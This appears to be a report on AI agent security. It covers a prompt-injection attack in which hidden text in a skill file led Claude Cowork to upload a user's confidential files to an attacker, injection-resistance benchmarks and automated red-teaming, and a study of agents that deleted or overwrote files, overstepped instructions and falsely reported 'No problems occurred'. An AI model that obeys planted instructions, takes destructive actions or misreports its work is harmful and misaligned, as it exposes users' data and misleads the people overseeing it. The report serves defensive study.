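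A sandbox also leaves the permitted folder exposed. A command like the one aimed at `qa,comma` could empty that folder, and a malicious package could send its contents to a stranger if the sandbox allows network access. A successful run on forty ordinary audits will not reveal a flaw that appears only when somebody sends a specially crafted file.

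## Instructions hidden in the files an agent reads

Two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an outsider could use it to steal a user's files. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how the attacker hid instructions in a document, which the agent followed when the user gave it the document. The attack didn't require a faulty script or access to the user's computer.

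Prompt injection of this kind can affect any agent that reads text from other people, such as the forty energy audits in the facilities manager's folder, which all came from outside firms.

### How the files got out

PromptArmor staged the attack as an ordinary piece of office work:

1. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It looked like a skill (a reusable instruction file). The attacker had formatted part of the text so that a person would not see it, but the model could still read it.
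3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the property documents with the skill.
4. After reading the hidden text, the agent uploaded the largest file it could find to the attacker's own Anthropic account. It did not ask for approval.

The file contained financial figures and parts of people's Social Security numbers.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost all internet addresses, partly to prevent this kind of theft. But Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list of allowed addresses included Anthropic's own service. The filter therefore could not stop data from going to another Anthropic customer.

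The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the weakness in Anthropic's chat assistant before Cowork was released, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but names Claude Code, not the chat assistant, as the affected product.

Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise such actions. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk after the report came out and began updating the virtual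 machine to restrict file access. Restricting access limits what an attacker can take, but it would not by itself stop uploads to another customer's account.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate. It used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records after reading a software guide that contained malicious instructions.

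The same firm, PromptArmor, later described a similar leak in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Copilot Cowork could send emails and Teams messages without the user's approval, which gave the attacker a different way to get the files out. The attack often succeeded, even with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model.

### Requests and documents in one stream of text

The model receives the user's request and the contents of any opened files as one long text. The harness marks where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the user's request over anything in a file. But the markers are part of the same text, and no separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in a file as a request.

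An agent that ignored every instruction in a file would be much less useful. `CLAUDE.md`, skills and the agent's own notes all consist of instructions, and a user may want the agent to follow a style guide or the directions on a form. In the Cowork demonstration, the user explicitly asked the agent to use the skill. The model must therefore decide whether each instruction serves the user's request, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

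The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim will be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that one text planted on a public web page or in a shared document can affect every agent that reads it.

### The three conditions for stealing files

An attacker can steal files this way only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private files and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but most defences only partly remove one.

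| Defence | Condition it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the agent only files they wrote themselves | Untrusted content | Web pages and add-on programs can still bring in outside text |
| A scanner looks for planted instructions before the model acts on a file | Untrusted content, in part | The scanner misses some |
| The user connects only the folder the task needs | Private files outside that folder | The agent can leak anything inside it |
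| The sandbox blocks the network | The way out for commands | The harness may have other ways out, such as email |
| The sandbox allows only listed addresses | The way out, in part | An allowed service may accept data from an attacker's account |
| The user approves everything the agent sends | The way out | A tired user approves it unread |
| A second model reviews the agent's actions | The way out, in part | The second model can make mistakes |
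| The developer trains the model to resist | None | The model sometimes obeys anyway |

In the Cowork demonstration, the property documents were in the connected folder, which the virtual machine does not protect. Rules that stop an agent from opening particular secret files also address the second condition.

The facilities manager can't avoid untrusted content, because the job is to read audits from outside firms. But the manager can put the audits in a folder with nothing else in it. If they are public documents, an attacker gains nothing by copying them. If the report also needs confidential files, the manager would need to block the ways the agent could send data out. This is hard because even fetching a web page can send data, since the agent chooses the address it requests and can put text from a file into it. Borah (2026) notes in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that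 Cowork can browse with the user's logged-in accounts. The agent could then also send data through any site where the user can post a message.

The three conditions apply only to theft. Even if an agent has no access to private files or the network, a planted instruction could make it delete files or put a false figure in a report. The instruction might also stop the agent from working. PromptArmor found that after Claude tried to read a text file mislabelled as a PDF, every later message in the conversation produced an error. It suspects that an attacker could trigger this deliberately.

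Agents can also leak data when nobody is attacking them. In the simulated office applications OpenAI used to test for destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed data it should not have in 14.1% of the relevant runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. With the policy on when to ask the user, the rates were 8.8% and 4.5%, so the policy helped Sol but made no clear difference to Astra. These tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer leaks. Scanning files for planted instructions does not prevent such leaks, but limiting the agent's access to private files and its ways to send data out still helps.

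### Planted sentences in notes and instruction files

A planted instruction can outlast the session in which the agent first reads it. Suppose one of the forty audits contains a hidden sentence claiming that all heating figures from that firm have to be halved, and the agent adds this rule to `notes.md`. A year later, in a new session, the agent reads the notes before opening any audit and halves the firm's new heating figures too. By then the manager may have deleted the original audit, and because the rule is in the agent's own notes, there is little to show the manager or the model that an outsider wrote it.

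An instruction file is an even better place for an attacker to plant a sentence, because the harness adds the file to the context of every session. If the agent can write to `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction planted elsewhere could lead the agent to add a line there. The scheduled Codex task that updates skills from the past day's sessions could copy a planted sentence into a skill while nobody is watching. In the Cowork demonstration, the hidden text was already in a skill. People keep skills to reuse them, so each later task that used the file would presumably expose the agent to the same text.

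Notes can also undo the precaution of splitting work between sessions. A user might have the agent read outsiders' documents in one session without network access, then work on confidential files in another session that has it. Neither session alone meets all three conditions. But if the agent copies a planted instruction into a notes file in the first session and reads that file in the second, the second session meets all three. The separation works only if a person checks the notes before the second session.

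The manager can keep the instruction file in a folder that the agent can read but not change. Version control shows which sentences each session added to the notes. If every note also cites the document it came from, the manager can find and remove everything the agent took from an audit that turns out to contain a planted instruction.

### Scores against collected attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI published results for two collections of known attacks. The attacks in one arrive through connectors, which link a model to other services. The other uses stronger attacks, which arrive through web searches and function calls (requests to other programs). A model that resists every attack scores 1.

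GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on the connector attacks and 0.910 on the others, while GPT-5.2 had scored 0.971 and 0.568. The failure rate on the harder test fell from 43% to 9% over several versions. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did better than Sol on that test, scoring 0.946. By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, which also publishes cheating rates. In the company's competitions, people try to make leading models leak data, destroy it or send money. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, so lower is better.

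| Collection | Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 8.5% |
| 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% |

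Results from the two collections cannot be compared directly. Attackers beat Sol 20% of the time with one collection and 27% with the other. The rates of 2.0% and 8.5% therefore do not mean that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Anthropic has released newer models since.

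An attack that succeeds 0.2% of the time can still have victims, because one document can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying the hidden instructions, about 20 will obey. Anthropic measured that rate with particularly effective attacks and without the extra safeguards in its products, so the number would probably be lower in practice.

### Attackers who keep trying

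Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. The Decoder reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual figures are probably lower because the model is easy to fool in some situations and very hard to fool in others. As with the cheating rates, a low average can hide the situations where the model is easy to fool.

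Anthropic found a similar pattern with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failed attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one. When Anthropic also scanned the results of tool calls for planted instructions, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, in four scenarios. Without the scanner, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, across 23 scenarios.

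Anthropic considers this test favourable to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim's agent is set up, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection. However, Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, and an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

### Why a high score does not cover new attacks

A test can only estimate how often a model resists attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can look for a different kind. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

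OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) supports this. It describes a model, also called GPT-Red, trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted it and finished their task. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, which has a perfect score on the known connector attacks.

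In scenarios it had not seen in training, GPT-Red also outperformed human testers, finding a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases compared with their 13%. An early version discovered a new type of attack, which no earlier collection of attacks could have included. It was made through the user's own messages and succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. On attacks planted in outside content, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 attempts to about one in 480. This large improvement was measured against an attacker that OpenAI had used in training.

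Another of OpenAI's tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, despite its perfect score on connector attacks, so its resistance to one set of planted instructions did not carry over to another. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

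Astra never followed the posts and did better than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. This suggests its training helps against at least some attacks that GPT-Red did not write.

A perfect test score also doesn't rule out future failures. Opus 5 resisted all the attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. At the 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of exactly the same kind. It gives no upper limit on the failure rate for new kinds of attack.

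The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals could use them. Such patching has to continue as long as attackers keep finding new methods. A limit on file or network access does not depend on recognising the attack. In the Cowork demonstration, the upload would have failed if the virtual machine had lacked network access, however the attacker had worded the document.

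## 290 reports of damaged files, and a filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues propose controlling an agent's file access through the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files. A program has to go through the filesystem to read or change a file, whatever command started the program.

The paper analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of faults that could let them do so. It also describes YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The name refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without approval.

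### How the researchers gathered the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, so they do not include July's home directory deletions. Most of them (205) came from GitHub, where users report faults in software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's database of security weaknesses (11). The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code had the most, with 97, followed by Codex with 61. Zhong and colleagues counted each event once and left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

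The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, in which harm occurred, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, faults that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers read 100 reports by hand to develop categories of harm and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own.

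Like the individual incidents, the reports can't show how often agents damage files or which product is most dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble. Claude Code has the most reports, possibly because it has many users and a public page for complaints.

Ordinary sessions look much less alarming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions whose logs developers had made public and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 90.5% of these, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That share is approximate, because a model judged the severity and matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a test sample. Still, most agent mistakes are probably a nuisance, and people are more likely to complain publicly when they lose files.

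### What happened to the files

The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that did not contain the answer.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | In the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
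| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

Agents damaged files by writing to them slightly more often than by deleting them. They replaced finished files with unfinished ones, emptied files, or overwrote real data with generated data. A file damaged this way keeps its name and place in the folder, so a user who only glances at the folder may not notice.

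In one report, Claude Cowork was working with documents that the user kept in iCloud. The files on the computer were empty placeholders for documents stored online. Cowork copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents. According to Zhong and colleagues, the documents came from a divorce case.

In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. Agents often have good reasons to access files outside the project, since programs read the user's settings and installers write to shared folders. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost all their server configurations and access tokens.

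An agent can fail to notice damage, so its closing message is a poor guide to whether files are intact. In one case, an agent erased a file and then reported "No problems occurred". Tang and colleagues found that agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.6% of the episodes they studied, so inaccurate reporting is not limited to the agents of people who have lost files.

Two of the shares probably don't reflect damage in general. The 8% of cases that users never noticed came from security researchers, and the true share is probably higher because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. The 40% of cases with permanent loss is probably too high, since people who get their files back in a minute have little reason to write about it.

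### Causes in the model and the harness

A report can have several causes. Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model in 168 of the 290 reports and one in the harness in 218, so at least 96 reports had both. The main causes also overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model did the wrong thing, did too much, or misused a tool | 130 |
| The model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
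| The model obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted | 21 |
| A shell command got around a rule that applied only to built-in tools | 77 |
| A filter judged a command by its text and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it | 41 |

The model's most common mistake was pursuing the wrong goal. One user asked Claude Code to reorganise a folder and archive whatever did not fit a category, but it deleted years of teaching materials instead.

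In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instructions from the context when it compacted a long session. A better model would not have helped, because no model can follow instructions that are no longer in its context.

The filters failed because a command's effect depends on the folder and the files it uses as well as its text.

Sandboxes blocked software tests, builds and access to graphics chips, but agents could still leak credentials the sandbox shared with them. Zhong and colleagues say repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox push users to switch it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

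Some harnesses can undo an agent's changes. But in 22 reports, the undo feature tracked only changes made with the built-in tools and missed those made through the shell, according to YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, which summarises an earlier draft of the paper. In another case, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, and the saved states needed to restore them were also lost.

The harness's share of the blame is probably too high, because people use GitHub pages to report faults in software. Some of the 83 weaknesses are complaints that a harness asked for approval too often. One real fault that damaged nothing was that Claude Code still asked about every file after a user had chosen to allow all edits in a session.

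### Approval fatigue

Zhong and colleagues found that users' most common failure was opting out of approving actions, by turning on full access or choosing "always allow". A session can include hundreds of approval prompts.

Other users tried to judge the commands but couldn't. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex showed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file to confirm the change. Codex also offered to stop asking about commands beginning with `sed -i`, which can edit any file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed how products ask for approval and found that most show the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information.

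Surveys suggest that many people approve permission requests without much thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a test of a new permission system. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

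Developers who review an agent's code carefully still often approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

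While these surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of themselves, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured behavior. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

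Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. The drop is good evidence of approval fatigue. But the testers missed more than four in five even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. They may also have cared less because the files were not their own.

Anthropic published the experiment to promote auto mode, whose reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test, the model blocked 83% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for.

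Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users could approve this many. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but they are also much easier to understand than shell commands. It might therefore work better to ask users fewer questions, about things they can judge, than to ask about every command.

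### Staging changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS reduces how often the agent has to ask before making a change, because the user can reject most changes afterward.

Suppose the facilities manager from the earlier example used Linux and had an agent work on the energy audits through YoloFS. The agent makes four changes:

1. It creates `heating.csv`. YoloFS puts the new file in a separate store.
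2. It renames `audit07.pdf` to `oakfield.pdf`. YoloFS records that the new name stands for the old file and copies nothing.
3. It overwrites `audit12.pdf` by mistake. YoloFS puts the new version in the store and leaves the original where it was.
4. It deletes `audit30.pdf`. YoloFS marks the name as deleted.

When the agent or its scripts read the folder, all four changes appear to have been made, but the forty audits on the disk still have their old names and contents. The manager can review the list of changes and then commit them, discard them or leave them staged. If the manager commits them, YoloFS applies the recorded changes to the real files.

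Staging covers the whole disk, so it would also hold a deletion in the home directory for review. In a test with the Linux kernel source code, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem, except that committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

### Snapshots the agent can return to

Many of the agents in the reports never noticed the damage they had done. After every command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that were created, changed or deleted. A command's own output often omits these changes, as when a deletion succeeds without printing anything.

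YoloFS also keeps snapshots of the staged files, and the agent can "travel" back to an earlier one. If `extract.py` empties the table of heating figures, the agent can return to the snapshot taken before it ran the script, correct the script and try again. The real files have not changed, so the agent does not have to interrupt the manager.

YoloFS records every change and every return to an earlier state in a journal. To rebuild an earlier state, it replays the entries that led to that state and skips the abandoned ones, but keeps them in the journal. The agent can therefore go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect the abandoned work. Filesystems such as ZFS can also restore a snapshot, but they then discard everything that came after it, including the evidence of what went wrong.

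YoloFS rejects any attempt from the agent's side to commit changes, answer a permission request or edit the rules. Zhou's astrophysics pipeline protects its checks in a similar way.

### Permission when a program touches a file

Nothing can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS has to control reading before it happens. Each file or folder has one of five settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
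| Allow | Programs can read and change files |
| Read-only | Programs can read files but not change them |
| Write-ask | Programs can read files, and the user decides about changes |
| Ask | The user decides about any access |
| Deny | Programs can't read or change files |

A setting for a folder applies to everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own. The manager could allow changes in the working folder, make the folder of audits read-only, and leave the rest of the disk on "ask".

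When a program tries to access a file set to "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name, the file's path and the kind of access. The user can answer just once or set a rule for the file or its whole folder. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. Users don't have to predict at the start which files a task will need, as they do with most sandboxes. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, Landlock, a Linux mechanism that some agents' sandboxes rely on, can't loosen its rules once they are in force.

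Users can usually judge a request to access a file more easily than a request to run a command, and their answer remains useful even if the agent writes its next command differently. But the rules apply to every program that opens the file. If a user permanently allows access to a login key so that the agent can upload work, any malicious program the agent runs later can also access the key.

Users may also write poor rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either case-by-case approval or a model's decisions. Writing a rule when a program touches a file may be easier than writing one in advance, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this with users.

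### A build with a malicious dependency

Zhong and colleagues use the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, which builds a Rust program and its dependencies, which are packages written by other people. One of these packages is malicious. During the build, it reads the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers, and changes the user's shell configuration.

With ordinary approval, the harness shows the user the command `cargo build`. The user has every reason to approve it, because building the program is part of the task. A filter would have found nothing suspicious in the command either. Afterwards, neither the user nor the agent knows about the key or the configuration, because they don't appear in the output of a successful build.

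With YoloFS, the build starts without asking the user anything and stops when the package tries to open the login key. The user sees this attempt and can tell that something is off, because building a program shouldn't require a login key. If the user refuses, the package can't read the key.

If the rules allow the change to the shell's configuration, YoloFS stages it and includes it in the list of changes after the build. The agent may notice that the build has altered an unrelated file and go back to an earlier state. If it doesn't, the real configuration stays as it was unless the user commits the changes, which the user can still reject.

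The key is protected only if access to it is set to "ask" or "deny". If an earlier rule allows access, the package can read the key and send it elsewhere, and discarding the staged changes will not undo that.

### Version control and ordinary sandboxes

Many programmers rely on version control to undo an agent's mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project without a review by the second model, partly because users can check those edits through version control. A folder of office documents is seldom under version control.

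Git can restore only saved versions of files in the repository. Agents also run Git commands, some of which discard unsaved work. In one report, Claude Code destroyed two days of unsaved work with a single command. In another, Claude Code deleted a project's whole folder, including Git's record of at least 76 saved versions that the user had not yet uploaded.

Anthropic has since given auto mode's reviewing model a way to check whether a project has unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them. YoloFS treats Git's records like any other files, so the user can recover them if an agent damages them.

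| Problem | Version control | Sandbox | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a file in the working folder | The user can restore the last saved version, if the history survives | The file is gone | The user can reject the deletion |
| The agent deletes files elsewhere | No help outside the repository | The sandbox blocks it | YoloFS blocks it, asks, or stages it |
| A program reads a secret | No help | Blocked only if the sandbox hides the file | Blocked if the user or a rule refuses |
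| A program sends data to a stranger | No help | Blocked if the sandbox restricts the network | No help |
| The user finds a mistake weeks after accepting it | The user can restore an older saved version | No help | The change is already in the real files |

Sandboxes, YoloFS and version control do not replace one another. A sandbox can block network access, which YoloFS does not control, and version control still helps after the user has accepted a bad change.

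### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the list of changes, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects, each with a routine command that did hidden damage. One command was supposed to tidy the layout of the code but also deleted the documentation. In some projects the agent could find the harmful step in a short script, but in others it was several files away or inside a compiled program without readable source code.

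They compared Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and also tested three other harnesses. Nobody told the agents to look for damage.

| Set-up | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | The agent undid the damage in 8, and it stayed staged in 3 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10, and the agent asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, and the agent asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9, and the command did not run in 2 |
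| Codex | The agent asked in all 11 whether to run the command outside its sandbox |

Codex's result is hard to score. Its sandbox stopped each command, and Codex asked the user whether to run it without the sandbox, showing the command but not the damage it would do. The paper records this as asking the user, while YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts it as catching none of the 11. That count is harsh because the user could have refused, though the experiment with paid testers suggests that most would not.

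With YoloFS, Claude Code did about equally well however deeply the harmful step was hidden. This makes sense, because it could judge the changes to the files without understanding the code. One of the compiled programs was supposed to be a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes. Claude saw that it had deleted two files, remarked that this "seems unusual for a linting tool", and undid the deletion.

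In the three cases that Claude accepted, the damage looked like part of the job:

| Command | Hidden damage | Why Claude accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the program | Copied the source code to another folder, then deleted the original | It took the deletion for a normal step in deployment |
| Install what the program needs | Overwrote two files of settings | It considered the new settings safe and expected |
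| Fix the configuration | Reset two files of settings | It took the resets for the fixes it had asked for |

The list of changes was accurate in all three cases. Claude detected that the deploy command had deleted the original source folder, but not that the user wanted to keep it. An agent can recognize that a linter shouldn't delete files, but often only the user knows which settings were deliberate.

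YoloFS prevented damage to the real files in all 11 tasks, since the last three sets of changes were still awaiting the user's review. But the test involved no users, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected those changes. A user might make the same assumption as Claude about a command called "deploy". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said they found it hard to review changes that were large or spanned several files.

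The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so two deleted files stand out. A real build can create thousands of files, and both the agent and the user could easily miss a single deletion in the list. Zhong and colleagues kept the projects small to give the agents a better chance of spotting the damage. This also helped the harnesses without YoloFS, but they still failed. Eleven tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, even for tasks like these. If they were a random sample, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

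### Routine work with fewer questions

Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 simple tasks, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, to check whether the safer filesystem made them fail or ask more questions. The files were inside the project, outside it or behind symbolic links. A program answered the permission prompts, always allowing the action and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The table shows the average number of times a user would have had to step in per task. The last column includes the tasks with links.

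| Set-up | Success | Questions per task inside the project | Questions per task outside it | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions users got compared with Claude Code alone, and nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project. Users got no questions there because they could reject the changes later. Outside the project, they got questions almost as often as with Claude Code alone.

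Codex completed every task and asked the user no more often than YoloFS did. Both let the agent change project files without asking, but Codex's sandbox can't undo those changes. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that the user can reject them afterwards.

The comparison with Claude Code is out of date. Zhong and colleagues used an early 2026 version that prompted the user about most shell commands, and auto mode has since replaced most of those prompts. They also told all the agents to work through the shell, to make the harnesses comparable, so the counts may differ in normal use. Each task was a single operation, so the results don't show how many prompts YoloFS would produce in a session of several hours. The number per task might fall as the user adds rules, or rise as the agent reaches new folders.

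Both sets of tests used models from early 2026 or before. A newer model might read a harmful script before running it, which would reduce the benefit of YoloFS, or judge the list of changes better, which would increase the benefit.

### Where YoloFS can't help

YoloFS runs only on Linux, and part of it has to run inside the core of the operating system. The code is public, but most office workers could not install it. The Davidovs' photographs were on a Mac and the emptied F: drive belonged to a Windows user, so YoloFS could not have protected either.

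People on those systems can imitate staging by running the agent in a sandbox that confines it to a copy of the folder. But the agent doesn't get a list of changes after each command unless the user sets that up, and programs can read files inside the sandbox without the user's approval.

Many of an agent's actions also happen outside the local disk, where the filesystem can't hold them for review. If the agent sends an email, deletes a customer's record from an online database or posts a document on a website, the action takes effect at once. Discarding the staged files afterwards would restore the folder but not undo the action, and could remove the local evidence of what the agent had sent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could offer the same protections by showing the effects of each action, making them reversible where possible, and asking the user first where they are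 not. For now, a user who gives an agent access to email or a database has to rely on the restrictions those services impose.
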